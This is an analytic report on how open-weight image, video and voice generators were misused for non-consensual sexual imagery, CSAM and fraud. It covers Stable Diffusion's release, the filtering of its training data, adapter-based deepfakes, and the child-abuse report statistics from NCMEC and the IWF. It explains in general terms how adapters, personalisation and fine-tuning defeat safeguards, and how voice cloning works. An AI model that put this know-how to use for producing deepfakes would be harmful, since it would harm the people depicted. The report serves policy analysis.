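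On 22 August 2022 the London company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model of similar ability, for anyone to download. Its announcement credits researchers at the company Runway and at a university in Munich with leading the work. A week later, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, "They released the whole thing."

The first open model of this quality came out on 22 August, 138 days (about four and a half months) after the first closed one on 6 April. The delay was 33 days if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI widened access. The first DALL-E had stayed about six months ahead of its imitation, which was much worse. All these figures are near the low end of the 3 to 12 months by which open models now trail closed ones on common benchmarks.

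OpenAI's decision to withhold its weights in April probably delayed abuse by four and a half months, given how quickly people abused Stable Diffusion. But it is hard to find anyone who used that time to prepare, and the House did not vote on the Take It Down Act until more than two and a half years later.

The delay might have been longer if OpenAI had withheld more than the weights. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* lists DALL-E 2 and Imagen among the projects whose insights went into the new model. Stable Diffusion 1 also relied on CLIP, a text encoder that OpenAI had trained and released openly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* claims that the 2022 wave of image generators would not have happened without CLIP. That is an opinion, but CLIP was certainly useful to OpenAI's competitors.

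Computing power did not hold developers up for long either. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a cluster of 4,000 high-end Nvidia chips over about a month, which was expensive but well within the budget of a funded start-up. The length of the delay before an open release depended on the most willing of the capable developers, and in 2022 Stability AI regarded openness as its mission. Google's stricter decision about Imagen therefore added nothing to the delay.

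### The leak and the safeguards

Stability AI planned a brief staged release. On 10 August it let researchers apply for the weights, and just over a thousand received them, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). More than 10,000 other testers were already using the model through a hosted service, making 1.7 million images a day.

Somebody then leaked the weights. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after hosted access began. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, users of an anonymous message board were making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked copy on 17 August. The public release came on 22 August, so the leak brought unrestricted use forward by about five days.

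Leaking the weights five days before their release did little extra damage, but it is discouraging for managed access. In 2012 the WHO's experts had doubted that dozens of laboratories could keep the details of the bird flu papers secret, and Stability AI was relying on a thousand people. Still, everyone who received the weights knew that the company meant to publish them within weeks, so they had little reason to guard them. A group that expected a model to stay private for years might be more careful.

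For the public release, Stability AI relied on a licence and a filter. Its post *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says the licence makes ethical and legal use "your responsibility", and anyone who passes the model on must include the licence. The filter was a separate program that examined finished images and blocked unwanted ones. The company switched it on by default and said in the same post that users could readily adjust it. Kamachee and colleagues add that Stability AI reported no test of whether people could use the model to make NCII, although it had thousands of testers.

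The licence, the gated preview and the filter were all separate from the weights, so a user who had the weights could ignore all three. The company's paid website ran the same model with content filters that customers could not remove, while people who downloaded the model used it without restrictions (The Decoder, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*). Kapoor and colleagues report that pornography made with modified versions spread quickly online, including images of real people who had not consented.

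Most of the early abuse targeted celebrities, whose faces the model could already reproduce. In September 2022 a technique appeared for training a model to reproduce a new face from a few photographs, and the adapters that followed extended the threat to anyone with pictures online.

### LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on about 2.3 billion images with English captions from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned images from the web. LAION, a nonprofit partly funded by Stability AI, published the list in March 2022. It had tried to remove illegal material by checking for known CSAM and suspicious keywords. It had also run a classifier that scored how likely each image was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe, but it left most sexual images in the dataset for users to deal with.

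In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that the dataset nonetheless contained CSAM. The material had been there for 21 months before anyone reported it publicly, and LAION took another eight months to publish a cleaned version, in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and revising the dataset did not change those models. Stable Diffusion 1, for example, had been available for 16 months when Thiel's report came out.

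It is unclear how much the CSAM contributed to what the model could do. The dataset also held many ordinary pictures of children and a lot of legal pornography, and the model's ability to combine the two may well have mattered more than the illegal images. Removing the illegal images was right in any case, because each one records a child's abuse.

Outsiders could find the problem because LAION had published its list, but the release of the model weights had made it impossible to repair. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* points out that OpenAI has not released DALL-E 2's training data and has described it only as hundreds of millions of captioned images. Nobody outside the company can therefore check how well its filter for explicit images worked.

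### Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a natural experiment

In November 2022, three months after the first release, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0, this time filtering sexual images out of the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content, so one had to be removed. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports his reasoning, and Creţu and colleagues reasoned the same way three years later.

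The company used LAION's classifier to remove any picture with more than a slight estimated chance of being unsafe. The model card gives the cut-off as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two versions form a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison that resembles a controlled test. One company released both open-weight models three months apart, under similar licences, but filtered the training data of only one. Civitai hosts derivatives of both. Kamachee and colleagues counted the sexual derivatives of each version and gave the ratio of sexual to other derivatives. Dividing each count by its ratio gives the number of other derivatives, which is about 75,700 for one version (37,075 / 0.49) and 930 for the other (186 / 0.20).

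| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 divided by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual derivatives | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Other derivatives (calculated) | about 75,700 | 930 | 81 |
| Sexual derivatives for each other one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.45 |

The 199-fold gap is the product of the two figures below it (81 × 2.45 ≈ 199). Most of the gap exists because people also made about 81 times fewer derivatives of version 2 for non-sexual purposes. The remaining factor of about 2.5 is how much sexual use fell relative to all other uses. Sexual derivatives were 33% of the total for version 1 and 17% for version 2.

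Version 2 had 186 sexual derivatives and 930 others. At version 1's ratio of sexual to other derivatives, it would have had about 456 sexual ones. The change in proportion therefore accounts for about 270 missing models, whereas tens of thousands are missing because hardly anyone built on version 2.

Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai for images, using three explicit words. They found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2, a ratio of 1,401 to one. The true gap is larger because the site stops counting at 100,000 results for any one search. They give no matching count of non-sexual images, so these results can't separate the filter's effect from the model's general unpopularity. If version 2 images were 81 times rarer overall, as the other derivatives were, a factor of about 17 would remain. That is much larger than 2.5, but nobody has checked the assumption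 behind it.

All these counts cover sexual content in general, much of which shows invented adults and harms no identifiable person. Kamachee and colleagues use them as a stand-in for counts of NCII, which seems reasonable for comparing two models but gives no estimate of the number of victims.

### Other reasons users rejected version 2

Some of the other changes annoyed users as much as the filter did. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a text encoder that LAION had trained on public data. Prompts that people had spent months refining stopped working. Adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose style was popular with users, no longer produced images in that style.

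Accounts differ on the cause. The Algorithmic Bridge says that the company removed artists' names and most celebrity images from the data. Mostaque denied targeting artists and said that OpenAI's undisclosed data had contained many artists and celebrities, while LAION's did not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, suspected that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. The loss of celebrities complicates the comparison, because a model that does not recognise an actress's name is less useful for making fake nudes of her, even if nobody has filtered out sexual images. The encoder may therefore account for some of the factor of 2.5.

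The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people because its classifier had marked them as unsafe. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was good at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get decent images of people. That would have put off portrait artists as well as pornographers, so filtering also caused part of the 81-fold drop in other derivatives, though unintentionally.

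Version 2.1 followed on 7 December. The company loosened the filter so that it discarded fewer harmless images, then trained the model further on the larger set. It said that the new filter still removed adult content and that the model now rendered people and anatomy better. The model trained with the strictest filter was therefore the newest for only a couple of weeks. The Civitai figures combine 2.0 and 2.1, and nobody has published separate ones. Because both versions used the same encoder, separate figures would have shown how much the strictness of the filter mattered.

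Users did not come back for 2.1, which suggests that poor pictures of people were not the whole explanation. But this does not show that users stayed away because of the missing sexual content. By December people had built many tools and derivatives around version 1, and anyone who switched would have lost much of that work. Some users did blame the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post saying that people abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images, while another post lists celebrities, artists and sexual content as its weak points.

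### Would users have repaired the filtered model?

Mostaque acknowledged that anyone could train sexual content back into version 2. He compared the base model to a plain pizza to which users could add their own toppings, and argued that adding something to a trained model is much easier than taking it out. Researchers also found that the unmodified version 2 models could still produce some explicit images.

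Creţu and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands someone trying to defeat it. They removed children from the training data, the option Stability AI had rejected. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a picture of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. They compared more than 20 automated methods of finding children in image collections. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions.

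They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and had people judge the results. They measured how many attempts a user needs to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Even if a filter cut r to one in a hundred, 300 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time, and each attempt takes seconds. In the experiment, users of the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to get the stand-in with high probability. Filtering did make the children in the pictures look at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

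Fine-tuning on a small set of images removed most of this remaining protection, and it could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out images of children give closed models limited protection and open models none. The filter also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to produce a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". Stability AI's filter had similarly made version 2.0 worse at drawing people.

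"None" is right for a person who knows how to fine-tune, but too harsh for someone who doesn't, at least until a skilled person shares the fine-tuned model. A more serious problem with applying the experiment to Stable Diffusion is that the two filters differed. Stability AI removed sexual images, which are harder to define than images of children, and nobody has run the same test on that filter at full scale.

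The Civitai figures cannot show whether people could have modified version 2 to make sexual images, because version 1 was still available and they had no need to. A person who wanted such images in December 2022 could spend time repairing version 2, or could use version 1, which already made them and had a growing library of derivatives. Version 1 accounts for 37,075 of the 37,261 sexual derivatives in the comparison, or 99.5%.

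The filter therefore probably had little effect on the total amount of abuse. The measured factor of 2.5 may also overstate what filtering can do, because if version 1 had not existed, some of the people who stayed with it would have fine-tuned version 2 instead, raising the sexual share of version 2's derivatives.

The order of release may have mattered more than the filter. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available model sets users' expectations and attracts the tools that later models have to compete with. If they are right, filtering in August 2022 would have achieved much more than filtering in November, because people would have built the early tools around a model that was bad at sexual images. The argument is plausible, though another developer could have trained an unfiltered rival on the same public dataset within months.

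Stability AI and Runway both published releases of version 1. Runway released version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. In a discussion on the model's page headed *Legal issue(s)*, users argued over who had the right to publish it. Runway's chief executive replied that sharing the new version was part of his company's mission.

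## Modified versions of open image and video models, 2022 to 2026

Much of the misuse of Stable Diffusion came through modified versions rather than the files that Stability AI and Runway had published. The original model could imitate celebrities but not private individuals, and running it took some technical skill. Within months, hobbyists had trained versions on pornography or on pictures of one person, written simple interfaces, and shared the results for others to build on.

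LAION published a cleaned version of its training dataset in 2024, but Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, point out that such corrections have limited effect on modified models. People train those models on small collections of their own and mostly do not disclose what is in them.

### How a small file changes a large model

Fine-tuning all of Stable Diffusion meant adjusting about a billion numbers and produced a file of several gigabytes to share. Low-rank adapters take much less computation to train and are much smaller to share. They add small trainable matrices to a model's layers (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025).

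A layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a weight matrix W, a table of learned numbers, to get the output Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry in W. An adapter leaves W alone and adds a change that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output y becomes

y = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16. A then has 16 rows and 4,096 columns and reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together, A and B hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, while W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, so the adapter is less than 1% the size of the matrix it modifies. At the same ratio, an adapter for a four-gigabyte model would be about 31 megabytes, roughly the size of ten phone photographs.

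An adapter's small size limits what it can do. At rank 16, it can change a layer's output in only 16 independent directions, far too few to teach a model to draw from scratch. But a model trained on billions of pictures can already draw faces, skin and lighting, so the adapter only has to add what distinguishes one face from others.

An adapter stores changes to one set of weights, so it works with that model and its close relatives but is of little use with others. Users who switched from Stable Diffusion 1 to version 2 had to give up their adapters. Users can also combine the changes from several adapters, which makes any one adapter hard to judge on its own. An adapter that reproduces someone's face may contain nothing sexual and still help make fake nudes if a user combines it with a model that makes sexual images.

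### From celebrities to anyone with photographs online

DreamBooth, the personalisation technique that appeared in September 2022, uses a few pictures to link a made-up word to a particular person or object, so that the model can place that subject in new scenes. It originally adjusted the whole model, but hobbyists soon got similar results with adapters. The method works equally well for a pet, a product or a classmate. Kamachee and colleagues note that social media photos, school yearbooks and family albums contain enough pictures of almost anyone to use it.

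There is some evidence that abusers took advantage of this. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by ActiveFence, a content-moderation company, that online threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. This is weak evidence because it gives no starting number and ActiveFence sells protection against the problem. Surveys also support the claim, though. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many students can hear of the same deepfake, so the share who are victims must be much smaller.

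Public collections of adapters probably understate the shift. A person who trains a model on a colleague's photographs has little reason to publish it, because strangers would not want it. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024. In January 2025 Wagner and Cetinic found 221,304 published adapters there, including some from earlier years and some trained elsewhere. So at least half of the adapters trained on Civitai in 2024 were not public there by January. Many were surely drafts, failures or harmless art styles, but outsiders could not check.

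### The Oxford count of deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted the published models that depict real people. Their data run to December 2024, before Civitai banned such models. They first collected every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", 34,439 in total. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were low-rank adapters. Makers added almost 2,400 in December 2024.

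The tag also covered people who were not film stars or singers. Over a thousand of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

For a second sample, the researchers took 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model, from Civitai and Hugging Face. Judging by the names and descriptions, they found 2,083 that depicted a real person, of which 2,008, or 96%, depicted women. They also checked the 100 most downloaded of the 34,439 tagged models and found that 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups.

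The researchers counted 2,804 uploaders of the tagged models. About half had uploaded a single model each. The other half had uploaded 96% of the total, including one user who had uploaded 975. Tips can't have been their motive, since all the models together earned about $1,500 in tips, or four cents each, although some uploaders may have earned money elsewhere.

Downloads were spread more widely across the models. The 100 most popular accounted for 1.43 million downloads, less than 10% of the total, so deleting them would have left most downloads unaffected.

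The researchers could not determine how many of these models people used to make sexual images. For ethical reasons they generated no images themselves and relied on the makers' tags. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 77 models "nude". Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models that depicted real people, so anyone who made such a model for sexual images had a reason not to tag it that way. Fourteen of the 100 most downloaded models depicted performers in adult material, which suggests that many users wanted sexual images.

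Makers also apply tags inconsistently, and some models may appear on both sites. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, since one person may make thousands of images with a file that another never opens. Models shared privately are missing, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the worst material, including CSAM, to circulate that way.

Their estimate of the effort is less reliable than their counts. They report that a maker needs as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes. The number of pictures comes from makers' own descriptions and an online guide, and the time comes from a video tutorial that assumed a graphics card most home computers lack. Even if the work takes several hours, a hobbyist could do it, and someone without the hardware could train an adapter on Civitai itself.

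Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux. In the second sample, 35% of Flux derivatives on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 11% of Stable Diffusion derivatives. By December, the share among Flux adapters had reached 44%. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the increase to Flux's better image quality and a design that made adapters cheaper to train.

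The sample may exaggerate the difference. It includes only models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names, while many makers name an adapter only after the person it depicts. It contains just 1,884 of the 34,439 deepfake models with the tag on Civitai. Still, the jump came in the month of Flux's release, so Flux probably contributed to it. New base models can apparently revive this kind of misuse even when older ones remain available.

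### Forty million images on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic, of the University of Zurich, studied Civitai as a whole, using data on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models that users posted between November 2022 and December 2024. Adapters made up 94% of the files shared, and complete models about 4%. About 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitated real people. That is close to the Oxford figure of 34,439, although the two counts are not fully independent because both rely on labels from the same site.

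The share of images that Civitai classed as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The category is broad, and when Wagner and Cetinic compared images of women and men, they included anything above the mildest of the site's five ratings, whether or not it was pornographic. About a third of the models carried an anime tag, and many of the images show invented characters. Automatic classifiers also wrongly label pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. The 80% therefore indicates what kind of site Civitai is, but doesn't measure how much abuse it hosts.

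Some of the increase may have been self-reinforcing. Wagner and Cetinic cite earlier research that found sexual images on Civitai get more responses from other users, which rewards the people who make them. Users who came for landscapes or book covers may also have left, which would raise the percentage too.

In a sample of about 40,000 images, software identified 6.2 women for every man and estimated the average age as 24 for women and 31 for men. Makers had tagged 21% of the models labelled "woman" as "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those labelled "man".

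Wagner and Cetinic also tested the ten most downloaded complete models with one-word prompts. The prompt "woman" mostly produced nudes, while "man" often produced men in professional clothes. A user could therefore get a sexual image without asking for one, and somebody who added a friend's face for an innocent portrait could easily have received a nude.

### Did video developers learn from image models?

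In 2025 open video models reached roughly the point that image models had reached in 2022. By then, their developers had three years of evidence that people would modify open models to make sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues looked for signs that the developers had acted on that evidence.

Kamachee and colleagues selected ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched for the families' names in six Reddit communities, three of them sexual, as well as on Civitai and in an archive of Civitai's models. They also counted videos on Civitai. They then calculated each family's share of the sexual results and its share of the other results. The table shows the four families they single out, with the sexual share first and the share of other results in brackets.

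| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |

Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest share of sexual results on both Civitai measures, while Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI, was slightly ahead on Reddit. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos posted on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos, so the 94% is weaker evidence than the other two columns that people chose Wan especially for sexual content.

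Kamachee and colleagues describe two other model families, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence for this is thin, because each family accounted for a larger share of sexual results than of other results on only one of three measures.

Kamachee and colleagues use sexual content as a proxy for NCII, as they did in their counts for Stable Diffusion. They chose it because searching for actual abuse would be legally and ethically risky, and because people mostly make and share such material in private. They acknowledge that the proxy is weakened by sexual videos that show cartoon characters. If people used one model family mainly for cartoons and another mainly for fakes of real women, a ranking by sexual content would be misleading. The researchers saw no family among the ten that was used disproportionately for cartoons, but they based this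 on browsing and did not count.

Search results only measure how often people mention a model, and short search terms such as "Wan" and "SVD" can match unrelated posts. The comparison also leaves out clips made by animating the output of image models, which Kamachee and colleagues consider a substantial fraction of AI videos online.

Closed models contributed too. Kamachee and colleagues ran the same Reddit search for Grok Imagine, a closed video generator whose owner, xAI, deliberately allowed sexual content. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in November 2025, shortly before the wave of abuse with Grok's image editor.

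### What the developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues also read the developers' technical reports on the ten model families. Four reports mentioned filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph. Only Nvidia's report on its Cosmos models discussed safeguards added after the main training, and only the CogVideoX report mentioned a safety evaluation relevant to sexual content. None mentioned evaluating safety after fine-tuning.

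A developer who tests only the published model learns how it behaves before anyone modifies it, but most of the evidence from image models concerns what people did after release. In an evaluation under fine-tuning, testers would train the model to produce the unwanted content and record how much data and computing they needed. The developer would then know, before release, whether a safeguard would last an afternoon or several months.

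The researchers read only reports in English, and companies may do work that they do not describe. They asked all ten developers for more information and got one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX. A company that had tested thoroughly would normally want credit for it, so the silence probably means that most had done little. Kamachee and colleagues suggest another reason, that publishing details gives critics something to examine. Either way, outsiders could not learn from these reports which precautions worked.

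Alibaba reported that it had scored all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtered it, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual videos on Civitai. The filter may have been loose, or it may have been strict and users added the missing ability, since Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that improve video models' sexual output. Alibaba did not answer questions about this, and without knowing how the unmodified model behaved, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

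The Wan case weakens the optimistic interpretation of Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users could ignore that model because they still had version 1, but they had a strong reason to build on Wan, and they did so even though its developer reported filtering the training data. The filtering may still have slowed them down.

Some researchers are working on safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. One approach is machine unlearning, which is further training to suppress an ability a model already has. Kamachee and colleagues say that unusual requests or a small amount of fine-tuning can partly undo most current methods. They cite one newer method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless images. A determined person can train for longer than that, and most of the research concerns image models. But this kind of safeguard is part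 of the weights, unlike a separate filter.

### What the American reports count

Nobody can count the images that people make privately, so public debate relies on reports to child-protection organisations. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, received 4,700 involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* at first gave a total of 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon and contained no information that investigators could act on.

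Amazon had been checking public web data for known abuse material before training its models on it. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon said that it had detected, removed and reported 1,098,047 possible cases in 2025. These reports resulted from a precaution, but in the statistics they looked like a huge increase in abuse.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion over the first figures for 2025 to a reporting form with a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick the box for material ranging from newly generated images to old photographs in training datasets. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, and newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a surge in new AI-generated images. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.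 Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files were probably not abuse material.

NCMEC has since changed the total. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives more than 400,000 reports for 2025, which is about what remains without Amazon's 1.1 million. It breaks them down as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user putting an abuse file into an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
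| A user trying to generate abuse material with an uploaded file and text | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that a company found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | more than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what | more than 200,000 |

About half of the reports are too vague to classify. Only some 7,000 clearly concern people who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material.

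Pfefferkorn concluded from the half-year figures that there had never been a massive increase. She was right about Amazon's share, but the full-year figures make her conclusion hard to maintain, because the 400,000 reports from other companies and the public are still six times the total for 2024. The real growth may be larger. Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if they all had the same box ticked, other companies and the public sent only about 36,000 that year, which would make the rise elevenfold. Part of the rise may reflect better detection or more cautious reporting by companies.

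These figures provide little evidence about open-weight models, because no company sees what people do with a downloaded model at home. Closed services could therefore raise the American totals whether private use of open models rose or fell.

Counts based on examining the files are a better guide to the amount of AI-generated material than counts based on companies' reporting forms. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled just over 11,000 that way. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with such material in 2024 and 2025. Many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

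### The British figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, counts images and videos that its analysts have assessed. In January 2026, the IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* reported that photorealistic AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, an increase of 26,362%.

The percentage is so large because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. If they had found 26, the increase would have been about 13,100%. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) later put the 2025 count at 3,443, three more than the earlier figure, which raised the increase to 26,385%.

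According to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 63,682 criminal videos in 2025. About 5% were AI-generated, up from almost none a year earlier. Analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the others. The timing of the increase fits the spread of capable open video models, but the totals do not separate videos made with open models from those made with closed ones.

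The IWF's count of AI-generated still images may have fallen in 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14%, which implies about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. Only 4,586 of the 2025 total were still images, which IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts at 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on. If both years' totals use the same definitions, still images fell by about a third while videos multiplied. Offenders may have switched to video, or the IWF's analysts may have come across different sites. The charity can count only what it finds or people report to it, and a single large collection can change a year's total.

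The number of still images then rose again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF elsewhere gives 4,586 for 2025, which makes the rise 38%.

Some of this material comes from personalised models of individual children. The IWF found subscription services that offered customers a choice of such models. It recognised some of the children as victims of earlier abuse, and photographs of that abuse had become training data for generating new images.

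Children with no such history are also targets. In the first six months of 2026, British children sent 420 reports to the removal service Report Remove about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

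## Voice cloning: withheld, sold and openly released, 2019 to 2026

Voice-cloning programs can make anyone appear to say anything, and people have used them for fraud, political tricks and smears. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) collected 569 incidents from an AI incident database and American fraud records, along with 1,067 reports directly from people in the United States. They cite a school athletic director who faked a recording of his principal making racist remarks, and criminals who imitated executives' voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million.

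Some developers withheld their voice models, while others sold access or published the weights, often within months of each other. Voice models are therefore a second case, after the image models of 2022, for studying what withholding achieves.

### How a model copies a voice

Text-to-speech programs once needed several hours of professional recordings to learn a single voice, and adding another voice meant recording and training again. In 2018 Google researchers described a method that could copy a new voice from five seconds of speech without retraining.

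*Real-time Voice Cloning* (Jemine, 2019) describes the three stages of cloning a voice. A speaker encoder turns a sample of the voice into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar voices get similar numbers. A synthesizer uses the embedding and the text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into audio. Developers train the encoder on many speakers so that it learns how voices differ, and a few seconds of speech are then enough to place a new voice among them.

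Microsoft's VALL-E, described in January 2023, works more like a chatbot that continues a piece of text. A compression program turns audio into a sequence of codes, and the model learns to predict codes from text. To copy a voice, the user supplies a sample, a transcript of it and the new words. Let x be the transcript followed by the new words, and let the sample take up codes c_1 to c_S. The model then generates codes c_(S+1) to c_N with probability

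P(c_(S+1), …, c_N | x, c_1, …, c_S) = Π P(c_t | x, c_1, …, c_(t−1)), for t from S+1 to N.

Each new code depends on the text and on all the codes before it, including those of the sample. In effect, the model continues the sample as if it were the start of a recording. In the training data the same person usually keeps talking, so the continuation comes out in the same voice. A second model fills in the finer detail of the sound. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a later version that generates the codes in small groups to save time but follows the same principle.

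*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), the original VALL-E paper, reports that three seconds of speech were enough to copy a voice, and that the copy could keep the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of speech, hundreds of times more than earlier systems. Alibaba trained its 2026 model Qwen3-TTS on more than five million hours, over 80 times as much as VALL-E. As a model's weights capture more about how people speak in general, it needs less information from the sample.

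Three seconds is a minimum, and longer samples give better copies. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, measured this for a Turkish system sold by their company, PatientDesk AI. On a scale where 1 means identical, the copy's similarity to the speaker was 0.56 with five seconds of audio and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. Noisy recordings worked badly and could make the model skip 29% to 49% of the words. These figures come from four speakers and one small model. But needing 30 seconds instead of three protects hardly anyone, because most people who post videos of themselves have published that much clear speech.

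This way of copying voices removes a control that existed for images. Between 2022 and 2024, making a convincing likeness of a private individual usually required training an adapter, and a model-sharing site could ban adapters of real people. Voice models of this kind need no separate file for each victim, so a site can only keep or remove the whole model. Filtering the training data is not an obvious substitute, because a model that has learned to read aloud in thousands of voices has already learned most of what it needs to imitate one more.

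### Who released what

Google published recordings made with its 2018 method but no code. Corentin Jemine, then a master's student at the University of Liège in Belgium, rebuilt the system from the paper and put his version online. Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* (2019) dates the release to June 2019. One student had made code for the method public about a year after Google withheld its own, helped by open copies of the method's individual parts.

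Microsoft did not release VALL-E. In 2024 its researchers reported that VALL-E 2 had matched recordings of real people on two standard tests. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* warned that the model could be used to impersonate people or fool voice identification, and said the company had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public.

In the same month as the first VALL-E paper, the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public. Within days, users of an anonymous message board were using it to imitate celebrities reading abusive texts, and ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to paying customers. Requiring a payment card makes misuse somewhat harder and gives investigators a name to start from, but it does not show that the person whose voice is copied has agreed.

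Open tools for voice conversion also spread in 2023. These tools change an existing recording into another person's voice, whereas cloning tools read new text aloud in that voice. Hobbyists used voice conversion to make songs in the voices of famous singers, including a fake duet by Drake and The Weeknd that circulated widely that April. Sharma and colleagues also list several open libraries that people use to clone voices on their own computers.

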